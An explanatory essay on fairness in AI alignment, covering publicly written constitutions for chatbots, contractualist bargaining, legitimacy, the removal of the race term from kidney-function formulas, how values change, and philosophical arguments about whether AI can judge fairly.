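Some developers train chatbots with a written list of principles, or "constitution". In this method, called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against the principles, then judges which answers follow them best. These judgments replace many of the human comparisons used in ordinary training. People can read and debate a list of principles much more easily than they can a reward model.

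In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the list of principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but who all had some familiarity with generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

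Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. To choose principles that both groups liked, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of supporters in one group by the share in the other:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement with 100% support in A and 70% in B has 90% support overall but scores 0.70. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included, even though its overall support is lower.

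The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with one by the AI company Anthropic, but emphasised objectivity and accessibility more. The researchers trained one model on each. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models were about equally good at language, maths and helpfulness. The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow specific principles.

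*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method softens this by giving a smaller opinion group real influence, but it protects only groups the software detects. If 3% of participants had a serious objection but otherwise voted like everyone else in group A, their objection would barely affect the score, even though its strength would matter under Scanlon's test.

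Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that the principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI. Human annotators face the same problem, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that they get too much unexamined freedom to decide which principle takes priority. If the hospital's stakeholders agreed to "save as many years of life as possible" and "help the sickest", they still wouldn't have chosen a ranking.

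Developers have continued to ask for public input. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with its published rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules. OpenAI still decided which suggestions to adopt, so the public was only consulted.

### Simulated bargaining

In 2020, Gabriel thought that most AI systems could not test reasons as contractualism requires. Gabriel later co-wrote *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that AI systems do something similar. They would estimate what the people affected would agree to, spending more effort on unusual or important cases. For routine decisions, a system would follow an existing rule. For harder ones, it could simulate a negotiation or ask the people themselves.

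One of their examples is a town that bans loud noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, a system that applies the ban according to its purpose would allow it.

They measure how good an agreement is by multiplying together everyone's gains, compared with what each person would have without it:

mutual benefit = gain to person 1 × gain to person 2 × … × gain to person N

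The system should choose the decision method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the cost of using it.

The researchers tested the idea on four AI models with 240 cases. Following a rule gave the right answer in half of the cases, while breaking it would benefit everyone in the other half. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that followed rules were brief but often wrong in the harder cases. Models that first chose between the two methods ranked between them in effort and accuracy.

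The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers using their own contractualist standard, so the experiment shows that models can apply this kind of reasoning, but not that real stakeholders would accept the results.

Organ allocation is also harder than the "hard" cases because not everyone can benefit. With ten livers and thirty patients, twenty patients gain nothing. The formula multiplies the patients' gains, so every choice of ten recipients scores zero. It is useful only for comparing policies that give every patient some chance of a liver.

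### Procedural legitimacy

Patients who lose under a policy may still have reason to accept it because of how the hospital reached the decision, even if they think the decision was wrong. This is called procedural legitimacy. Similarly, people who lose an election often think the voters made a mistake but accept that the winner may govern.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, review evidence that people are more satisfied with a result, even an unfavourable one, when they think the process was fair. People care about being able to speak and about whether the decision-makers seem willing to consider their needs. In one study, Lee and colleagues had groups use an algorithm to divide goods. Letting participants discuss and change the result made it seem fairer, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was, while explaining how the algorithm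 worked did not. Participants may have valued being able to change the result, or they may have discovered that the algorithm's division was already the best available.

People can feel satisfied with a decision without having a reason to accept it. A hospital could secretly settle on a policy and then listen politely to patients, some of whom might go home content. Patients would have a much better reason to accept the policy if their arguments could have changed it.

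### The case against democratizing AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people, more directly, in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that AI doesn't create a need for legitimacy that wider participation would meet, and that such participation overlaps with existing institutions, takes resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates moral problems and oversights. Himmelreich also considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate calls for it, and proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead.

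The liver scheme gives this argument some support. Britain already has committees that oversee transplants and a panel that hears appeals about listing. PSC Support's complaint that agreed changes had waited more than five years was about administration, and more consultation might have delayed them further. Taking part in public consultations also requires time and money, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that groups with more of both can dominate them.

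Wielinga and Buijsman reply that participation has value beyond improving results. If an AI system shapes people's lives, they argue, giving those people a say is part of treating them as equals and not dominating them. *To democratize or not to democratize AI* adds that communities have local knowledge that can make AI systems less harmful, but urges care about who takes part. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identifying eight arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions.

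Himmelreich's point about overlap is strongest where a public body is already in charge, and weaker for a chatbot company whose rules affect millions of people who can't vote out its managers. In the hospital case, the two sides could agree on much. Giving patients a real vote on the existing oversight committee would make the administration more democratic without creating a new institution.

### Unequal power and missing voices

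Negotiation can reproduce the inequalities that people bring to it. Suppose two hospitals could save ten more livers a year by sharing a program, and they choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over working alone. If neither could save any alone, each gets five. If the larger hospital could save four alone, it gets seven and the smaller one gets three, because (7 − 4) × 3 = 9 is the highest possible product. Patients at the smaller hospital get fewer livers because their hospital had a weaker alternative to sharing.

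The larger hospital might refuse a deal that favored it less. That would explain why the smaller hospital would sign, but it gives the smaller hospital's patients no reason to consider the deal fair. Behind a veil of ignorance, nobody would know which hospital they would need, so the larger hospital couldn't use its advantage.

Outside the veil of ignorance, the people with the most at stake often have the least power. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, the communities most affected are the least able to correct the system. Inequality can also influence what people ask for. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about care, risk and standing up for themselves. Patients used to poor treatment, for example, might accept a bad offer without complaint.

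Some stakeholders can't take part, such as infants, unconscious patients, and people who will need a liver in ten years. Contractualism can count their objections because it depends on what they could reasonably reject, not what they say. But someone else has to work out those objections. The welfare surveys by Dong and colleagues suggest this is difficult, since people who weren't receiving benefits misjudged what claimants wanted even when they could be paid for accuracy. An AI that simulates absent stakeholders could make similar mistakes. The hospital could appoint advocates for them and check its assumptions with people in similar situations, such as parents of children with liver disease.

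### When agreement fails

Even a fair and well-informed discussion may leave some people who want to put the sickest first and others who want to give priority to the young. The hospital then needs another way to decide:

| Fallback | When it works well | Problem for the organ-ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| A vote | The options all respect people's rights, and a decision can't wait | The same small group of patients may lose every time |
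| A veto | One group faces much greater harm than the others | Blocking a new ranking keeps the old one, which may be worse |
| Compensation | Money can make up for the loss | Money can't make up for dying on the waiting list |
| Separate systems | One group's choice doesn't affect another's | Every group needs livers from the same limited supply |
| Not building | The existing way of deciding is better | Doctors still have to choose who gets each liver |

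A vote is the most practical choice for the hospital, if deliberation has first removed the policies that are hardest to justify. No voting rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, but patients can reasonably accept an imperfect rule that everyone knew in advance. The hospital should also set a date to reconsider the policy, so that people who lost the vote have a chance to win later.

A veto gives more protection than a right to be heard. Welfare recipients on an advisory council in Amsterdam could object to a fraud-detection program, but they couldn't stop the city from testing it. But if every group could veto everything, the hospital might never change its ranking. A veto could instead cover only features that a group finds degrading, such as a penalty for having a disability.

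Compensation and separate systems suit other kinds of AI better. If a government's AI wrongly rejected welfare claimants, the government could pay them the benefits they missed, plus compensation for the hardship. It could also let each claimant choose between a quick decision by AI and a slower one by a public servant. That choice might not be entirely free, since someone who can't pay this month's rent may feel unable to wait eight weeks.

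Deciding not to build a system also benefits some people and harms others. If the hospital abandons its program, its doctors will go on ranking patients by their own judgment, and the patients who do badly under that arrangement can ask for a justification too.

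## How notions of fairness change

When a hospital reviews its ranking policy after a few years, its surgeons and patients may answer differently than before. Some may have changed their minds about what is fair, while others may have learned something new about transplants or answered carelessly. The hospital needs to know which, because each calls for a different response.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

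Suppose a surgeon ranks the same two patients twice, a year apart. The first time, she puts a 65-year-old ahead of a 30-year-old. The second time, she puts the 30-year-old first. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Kind of change | What happened | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, same standard | She has always wanted each liver to add as many years of life as possible. She has now learned that the benefit score ignores everything after the fifth year. | Correct the forecast |
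| New conception of fairness | She used to think fairness meant adding the most years of life. She now thinks it means giving everyone a chance to grow old. | Reconsider the program's goal |
| New value | She has come to care about reciprocity, and the younger patient is a registered organ donor. | Decide whether reciprocity should count |
| Noise | The patients seemed about equal to her, and she picked one arbitrarily each time. | Leave the program alone |

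A record of her choices would look the same in all four cases, so it would help to ask her what would make her change back. If she would return to her old ranking on learning that the score did count later years, only her beliefs about the facts have changed. Strictly speaking, only a new conception or a new value counts as value change.

Real changes don't always fit one row of the table. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) recounts the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's longer list of ways values change. It also includes giving a value more weight than before and applying an old value to new things. For example, a surgeon might come to care more about equality without changing what she means by it.

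### A pragmatist account of value change

In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) draw on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey to explain why values change. They treat values as tools that people carry over from past experience to judge new situations. A tool that worked well before may not suit a new problem.

On this account, notions of fairness begin to change when people encounter a situation that feels wrong before they can say why. Their immediate reaction conflicts with a value they already hold. They try to identify the problem, then test a solution to see whether it works. Dewey called this process inquiry.

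Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate it with Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants all four but also believes in sharing fairly. After considering how hungry each of them is, she decides she should have three slices and Bob one. Van de Poel and Kudina add that it would make sense for her to ask Bob.

If Jane's new interpretation of fairness applies only to this lunch, the change is called *value dynamism*. If many people reach similar conclusions about many goods, a society's general idea of justice may move from equal shares towards shares based on need. This is *value adaptation*, and the older idea can survive alongside the new one. People in a society with no idea of justice might fight over food so often that they try sharing, find that it works, and come to value it, which would be *value emergence*.

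Technology can start this process by creating new situations. When Google introduced its camera glasses in 2013, it presented privacy as users' control over their own data. That didn't help people sitting across a restaurant table from a user, and they began to think about privacy in other ways. Van de Poel and Kudina consider sustainability a value that emerged in the twentieth century, as environmental damage became a global problem. In a 2022 summary of *Understanding technology-induced value change*, van de Poel adds that people came to value explainability because machine learning was so opaque.

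The boundaries between these categories are blurry, as van de Poel and Kudina acknowledge. They classify Europe's "right to be forgotten" online, which dates from 2014, as value adaptation. But a British law from 1974 already meant that people no longer had to disclose some old criminal convictions, so the right may only be an old value applied to the internet.

A bigger difficulty is that people can stop feeling uneasy for bad reasons. If patients from a remote region complain about a ranking for years and then give up, the hospital may think it has solved the problem. Van de Poel and Kudina can reply that whether a solution works depends largely on the world, not only on how people feel about it. On this view, the patients' silence doesn't count as success if they are still dying on the waiting list. But people with different conceptions of fairness will still disagree about whose problems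 a solution has to solve.

### The race term in the kidney formula

A change in American kidney medicine shows how several kinds of change can combine. Doctors rarely measure kidney function directly because doing so is slow and expensive. Instead, they measure creatinine, a waste product the kidneys remove from the blood, and use a formula to estimate kidney function.

Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, describe how race entered the formula. In 1999, researchers used data from 1,628 patients to develop a new version. They found that Black patients had more creatinine in their blood than white patients of the same age and sex whose kidneys worked equally well. They therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.21. A formula from 2009 used a smaller multiplier:

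estimate for a Black patient = estimate for anyone else with the same creatinine, age and sex × 1.159

This affected who could get a transplant. Patients not yet on dialysis can begin accruing time on the American waiting list once their estimate falls to 20 or below. A non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient with the same test result, age and sex had an estimate of 20.9 and did not. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner without the race term.

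The scientific case for the multiplier also weakened. Mohottige and colleagues recount that staff in the 1999 study assigned race by skin colour and counted Hispanic and Asian patients as white. The study's researchers suggested that Black people had more muscle, which produces creatinine, but the studies they cited had serious flaws. Later research found that formulas with the multiplier performed poorly in several African countries and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African descent in Europe.

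In July 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the use of race in assessing kidney function. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the six criteria the task force used to compare the alternatives over ten months, including accuracy, the diversity of the people whose data went into each formula, and whether the approach was centred on patients. A race-free formula followed in September 2021, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*. Its developers had fitted it to the data again rather than just removing the race multiplier from the old formula.

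Two ideas of fairness conflict here and, as in the COMPAS dispute, they differ on which cases are alike. The race-free formula always gives the same estimate to two patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The 2009 formula was meant to give the same average estimate to Black and non-Black patients whose kidneys worked equally well.

The race-free formula sacrifices some accuracy. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests, reports that the formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping the race term because the original formula led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black people with the same measured kidney function. Williams also projects that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney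 disease under the new formula. Any who were correctly diagnosed may miss treatment they need.

Better tests can reduce this conflict. Mohottige and colleagues report that a formula combining creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, performed better than formulas using either one alone.

### Correcting the waiting list

From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplant lists, prohibited formulas that included race (OPTN, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*). This helped future patients but didn't restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost, so OPTN approved a correction that took effect on 5 January 2023 (OPTN, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*).

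Under the rules in OPTN (2025), patients qualify if the transplant system lists them as Black and they have a recorded estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or lower without the race term. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to check their entire lists.

HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* summarises Khazanchi and colleagues' study of the policy's results. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 patients gained waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years and the mean was about 2.4, so some patients gained much more than most. Among Black patients, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings.

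Moving some people up the list moves others down. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the transplant rate didn't change significantly for non-Black patients and remained highest for white patients. Total transplants per patient rose over the same period, which may have hidden a small loss for non-Black patients.

The correction also missed some eligible patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* looked at 274 of them at one transplant centre. Only 109 regained waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and another nine had died. Deleting a multiplier from a program takes minutes, but the institutions had to agree to do it, and many no longer had the information to undo its effects.

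New facts explain much of this change. Someone who only wanted accurate estimates could have turned against the race term after learning how poorly it performed in Africa. But others would have rejected it even if it had been accurate on average, because their conception of fairness ruled out estimating a person's kidney function from a social category. The correction that followed was deliberate rather than noise, and it applied an old value, making up for past wrongs, to harm from a formula. In Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients*, Khazanchi calls this a "reparative" approach.

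### Discovery, revised agreement or difference

Philosophers disagree about what it means for fairness to "evolve". Suppose the reformers were right to remove the race term. A moral realist, who thinks some things are fair or unfair whatever anyone believes, would say the term had been unfair since 1999 and doctors eventually discovered this, so only their beliefs about fairness changed.

Constructivists think fair principles are those people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as Rawls's veil of ignorance. On this view, the change was a revised agreement. It was an improvement if the new agreement was reached under conditions closer to these, for example because people knew more about the formula or because Black patients had more of a say. New circumstances can also change what people would agree to, as when surgeons became able to transplant organs and people first needed a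 principle for allocating them.

A relativist thinks that standards of fairness hold only relative to a society or a person. On this view, the race term might have been fair by the standards of 1999 and unfair by those of 2021, with neither set of standards closer to the truth. A relativist can still criticise people for breaking their own standards. But they can call the abolition of slavery progress only by standards that some people hold and others don't.

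The three views have different implications if the public becomes more prejudiced. Suppose most people come to think that a hospital should rank immigrants last. A realist can say that most people are wrong. A constructivist can say that immigrants could reasonably reject the principle. A relativist could personally oppose it, but would have to accept that it was fair by that society's standards. Realists and constructivists therefore have good reason to resist a defence of an AI system that simply follows public opinion.

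In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) considers whether values could be based on people's desires. This would easily explain how values change, but it risks treating all desires as equally good. One response is to count only desires that people want to have, which would exclude a smoker's unwanted craving for a cigarette. Another relies on people's concern for one another. The philosopher Graham Oddie showed that if everyone adjusts their desires to account for other people's, a group can come to want the same things. But if one person cares only about himself, the group may reach an unfair agreement in which everyone wants what he wants.

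Van de Poel finds it more promising to think of values as beliefs about what is good. People would then be justified in changing their values when new information or experience justified changing those beliefs. This fits the kidney case well, although people can still disagree about how much change a given experience justifies. Van de Poel also classifies changes in values as progress, regress, morally neutral, or too uncertain to judge.

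### The retreat from disparate-impact liability

Governments can change their official standard of fairness without learning anything new. American civil rights law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means putting one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, even unintentionally. In 1971, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores but couldn't show they were relevant to its jobs. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991.

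On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. These steps have mainly changed federal enforcement. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, because only Congress can repeal the employment law that allows them. States can also set their own rules, and New Jersey adopted detailed ones in December 2025.

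Supporters of the retreat argue that fairness means applying the same rules to each individual. They worry that employers who fear disparate-impact claims will hire by race to keep their numbers balanced. Opponents argue that a rule can be unfair because of its effects on people, regardless of intent. They add that intent is especially hard to prove when a program makes the selection. The two sides disagree mainly about what fairness means, but also about how employers behave.

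Whether the retreat is progress depends on which conception of fairness is right, and a change in official policy doesn't settle that. An employer that adjusted its hiring program to match federal enforcement both before and after 2025 would have followed the official standard each time. If either side is right about what fairness requires, at least one of those adjustments made the program less fair.

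Official standards can also differ from what people believe. Van de Poel describes a similar gap between social norms and people's beliefs. In some countries, female genital cutting is widespread even though surveys find little support for it, partly because people wrongly think everyone else approves. A system that learned values from laws or common practice could miss such gaps.

The race term in the kidney formula explicitly treated Black patients differently, unlike the rules in a typical disparate-impact case, so people on both sides of the disparate-impact debate could object to it. *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a Black veteran won the right in February 2026 to proceed with a Title VI lawsuit over inflated kidney scores. Title VI prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programs.

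The two sides are more likely to disagree about the correction, which is available only to Black patients. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant By Race Policy* (2026) quotes a federal rule, effective 1 July 2026, under which allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". Someone who interpreted the rule strictly might object to the correction. Its defenders could answer that it restores only the time that an earlier use of race took away, and that each patient has to prove the loss from medical records.

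### Changed answers over two weeks

Developers who train AI on people's choices need to distinguish changes in values from random variation in answers. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such choices are by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes, and the years of life the patient would gain.

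Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. The researchers analysed responses from the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often when each patient was better on several features, when they took more features into account, and when they spent longer deciding. So the changes weren't purely random, although people may also be less consistent simply because a choice is close.

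The researchers also trained a simple model on each person's answers from each session, then checked whether the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased, with a correlation of −0.12. They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | Typical pattern |
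|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed their focus |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

These numbers don't show how common instability is, because dividing people at the median makes about half of them "unstable" on each measure, however small the differences are.

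Finally, the researchers tested how well AI could predict people's choices. One type of neural network, trained separately for each person, made 16 more mistakes per 100 predictions for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 per 100, but that model did worse for every group.

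Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer only 80% of the time, even a perfect model of their views will be wrong about 20% of the time. Noisy answers also make models trained on different sessions differ, which could make a person's values appear to change when they haven't. Better evidence of real change comes from the least stable group, for whom the models' errors grew as more time passed after training. This pattern was clear for three of the four sessions used for training.

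Even then, the choices don't show why people changed. If participants came to rely on one feature because they had worked out what mattered most to them, an AI should follow their later answers. If they were tired and looking for a shortcut, it should follow their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

The study also lasted at most two weeks, and its participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions. The race-free kidney formula came 22 years after the 1999 one. A study this short can measure how much people's answers vary, but not how a society's conception of fairness changes.

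### Legitimate value change

Even a lasting change in values may not deserve respect. If a company secretly manipulated patients into thinking they deserved worse care, a hospital would have no good reason to act on their new view. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. Preventing legitimate change could contribute to value lock-in, in which one period's values become hard to revise.

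Three criteria help to identify legitimate change:

- **Reflection:** People have considered the reasons for and against their new view, and they still accept it.
- **Information:** They had access to the relevant facts, and the change doesn't depend on false beliefs.
- **Absence of manipulation:** Nobody bypassed their judgment, and they were free to resist the influence.

These criteria are about how a change happened, so they don't guarantee a good result. Well-informed people can think carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, and someone could trick a selfish person into becoming generous.

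The kidney reform does fairly well on these criteria. The task force took ten months, examined evidence and considered several alternatives. Williams complains that the debate overlooked how well the original formula matched measured kidney function, which is partly a complaint about information. If Williams is right, supporters of the reform have a reason to reconsider it, even if they end up keeping it.

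The criteria are harder to apply when AI has influenced the change. Imagine surgeons see a program's ranking, based on the five-year benefit score, before they choose who gets each liver. At first, they often override it in favour of younger patients. Three years later they rarely do, and they sincerely say the program's rankings are fair. The hospital now plans to retrain the program on their recent decisions.

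The surgeons may have learned from the program, or they may have got used to it. They fail the information test if they never saw how long patients lived after the fifth year. They may pass the reflection test, because they endorse their new view when asked. Manipulation is harder to assess. Nobody set out to deceive them, but a ranking that appears first, when they have little time, can influence them without any reasons being given.

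The surgeons' current approval doesn't show that the change was an improvement, since the program may have produced that approval. Kanwal and Tran propose judging an AI's influence partly by whether people endorse the result according to the preferences they end up with. Successful manipulation could pass that test, so they call for separate limits on manipulation. Judging the change by the surgeons' original views could instead rule out an improvement, because people often reject a better view before they understand it.

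Requiring approval from every standpoint would be too strict. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule by Carroll and colleagues under which an AI's policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of a person's preferences. They point out that following this rule would probably often mean doing nothing. In the hospital, that could mean keeping a program that is already influencing the surgeons.

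A more practical question would be whether the surgeons accept how the program influences them. The hospital could explain the five-year limit, show them longer-term results, and have them discuss some cases before they see the ranking. If they still favoured the program's approach, their new view would be much more legitimate, even if their decisions did not change.

The hospital could also hide the ranking in a random sample of cases. If surgeons still chose older patients just as often, the ranking probably wasn't influencing their individual decisions, although three years of using it might have changed their general views. If they went back to choosing younger patients, retraining the program on their recent decisions would mostly reinforce its own rankings. Patients should join this review too, since the surgeons' approval doesn't show that patients would accept the change.

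## The argument that AI cannot understand fairness

Surgeons who look at a program's ranking of liver transplant patients may notice something about a patient that the program's designers never considered. Several philosophers argue that fair judgment depends on noticing such things, and that nobody can rely on an AI system to do it. If they are right, people could still revise a program when their ideas of fairness changed, but they shouldn't expect the program to recognize that something had become unfair.

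### The care robot

*Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) describes a robot that reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine. If he refuses, the robot has to decide whether to alert his family.

The right answer depends on the man and his relatives. He may be confused, or may have thought carefully and decided against the medicine. His relatives may be worried about him, or so overbearing that he would hate them to know. Graff uses the term *moral sensitivity* for the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. People with this skill often see what to do without reasoning step by step.

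The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules could replace moral judgment, a thesis known as uncodifiability. However subtle the rules, he thought, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". On this view, rules can be useful, but someone still has to see when to apply them.

Applied to fairness, the argument runs as follows:

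1. Judging fairly requires seeing which features of a case matter, and how.
2. No finite set of rules captures this for every case.
3. So an AI system that judges fairly would have to learn from examples.
4. We can rely on a learner to extend examples to new cases as we would only if it shares our form of life. This is Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase for the reactions and practices that people share through their biology and upbringing.
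5. AI systems do not share our form of life.
6. So we can't rely on AI systems to judge fairly, which means they lack moral competence.

The first premise is hard to deny, because even the rule that similar cases should be treated similarly is useless to someone who can't tell which cases are similar.

### Why rules run out

Programmers could give the care robot a rule such as "If the patient refuses a medicine, and going without it could be fatal, alert the family." They could add an exception for overbearing families, but they would then need a rule for what counts as overbearing. A daughter who phones every day might be affectionate or controlling, depending on her tone of voice and what happened between her and the patient twenty years ago. Rules can only mention features that recur, but Graff, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, argues that what matters in a relationship is often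 unique to it.

Arvan (2018), in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, adds that a rule needs an interpretation. If programmers fix the meaning of "never lie" strictly, the machine will tell a murderer where the victim is hiding. If they let the machine interpret its rules freely, it may find a terrible loophole, as the computer in the film *I, Robot* does when it enslaves people to protect them from harm. And if the machine learns how to interpret rules from human behaviour, it may learn our failings too.

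People handle this problem by imagining different pasts and futures and by negotiating with each other over what a rule should mean. Arvan thinks that AI with more processing power could do this more reliably than people do. Someone can therefore agree that rules need flexible interpretation and still think that AI could provide it.

One objection is that people also make moral mistakes, so machines should not be held to a higher standard. Graff replies that people can correct one another. If a nurse ignores a patient's embarrassment, a colleague can point it out, and the nurse may become more considerate in general. Adding an exception to a robot's rules fixes only the cases that the exception covers.

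### Why examples may not be enough

Most modern AI systems do not follow written moral rules, so the second premise doesn't count against them directly. A neural network learns patterns from examples without anyone having to put them into words. Graff cites an early experiment in which Guarini (2006) trained a network on 60 students' judgments of moral cases. The network then judged new cases with some accuracy.

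McDowell's point was about general rules that someone applies mechanically. A trained network is a finite program, but that alone doesn't make it a set of rules of this kind. If uncodifiability prevented every finite physical process from understanding fairness, it would be hard to explain how human brains understand it.

Graff's objection to networks is that any set of examples fits more than one pattern. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule "add two", which gives 10 next. They also fit this formula, which gives 34:

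nth number = 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

Suppose the robot's patient can't eat gluten but sometimes forgets, and the robot learns from examples to stop him buying bread. A person would understand that the point is to protect his health. The robot may have learned only to react to things that look like bread, so if the shop started selling gluten-free loaves, it would stop him buying those too. Image classifiers have made stranger mistakes, such as labelling a panda a gibbon after researchers changed the picture too slightly for people to notice.

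Children see the point of moral examples partly because adults explain it. A parent asks, "How would you feel if someone did that to you?", and the child understands the question and the tone of voice. Graff thinks networks lack this background and learn only from labels such as "wrong".

Neural networks have nevertheless learned to recognise images and write fluently, though these skills also seem impossible to reduce to rules. Graff expects more trouble with morality because a moral situation can include years of shared memories, which are hard to put into training data, and because society keeps producing situations that no past example covers.

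Even so, Graff accepts that a trained system could in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person. However, we couldn't know this in advance. That is a reason to be cautious about deploying AI, but it doesn't show that AI cannot understand fairness.

### Human life in text

The fifth premise is weaker for a chatbot than for a robot that has seen only pictures of bread. Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including apologies, court judgments, advice columns and novels. Such writing explains why some people avoid gluten, so a model trained on it has better evidence than the shape of a loaf.

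Chatbot training can also include more than labels, as in Constitutional AI, where a model criticises its own answers. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to imagine another person's point of view, which Graff says we can't ask of a network. The chatbot may reply "I see your point" without any lasting change in how it judges, but people do that too. With either, we can check whether a correction carries over to new situations.

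Text contains little about the way this patient's son looks at him, and less about people who rarely write or are rarely written about. A chatbot might have a lot of information about families in general and almost none about this one. It would then be a poor judge of whether to call the son, but so would a person who had just met the family.

Sharing a form of life seems to be a matter of degree. The argument holds only if AI shares too little of our form of life to generalise reliably. Whether it does probably varies from task to task, and philosophy alone can't settle the question.

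### Practical wisdom

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons (2023) argue that machine learning could not give AI practical wisdom, which is Aristotle's term for the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle distinguished this from good character, which is a matter of reliable habits. Well-meaning teenagers can have good character without practical wisdom, and Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that machine learning might reach this "nice teenager level" morality. They don't think it could go further, because training captures regularities and practical wisdom is not a regularity.

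Groff and Symons are especially doubtful that AI could rank competing values. Suppose you promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then got the chance to see a band you have wanted to see all your life, a night's journey away. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while many adults would forgive you for going. In medicine, respect for one patient can conflict with fairness to all patients. Developers could train a system on examples of respect and examples of fairness, but it is unclear how the system would determine which should take priority. A third set of examples might teach it that, but Groff and Symons ask whether that lesson would need ranking too.

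This regress isn't inevitable. Developers can train a system on cases in which respect and fairness conflict, so that it learns an overall judgment instead of two separate principles. Groff and Symons could answer that the system would still only generalise from other people's judgments, and that its weights would be arbitrary unless those people were wise. But wise people also learn from experience, and Aristotle thought that the young lacked practical wisdom partly because they lacked experience.

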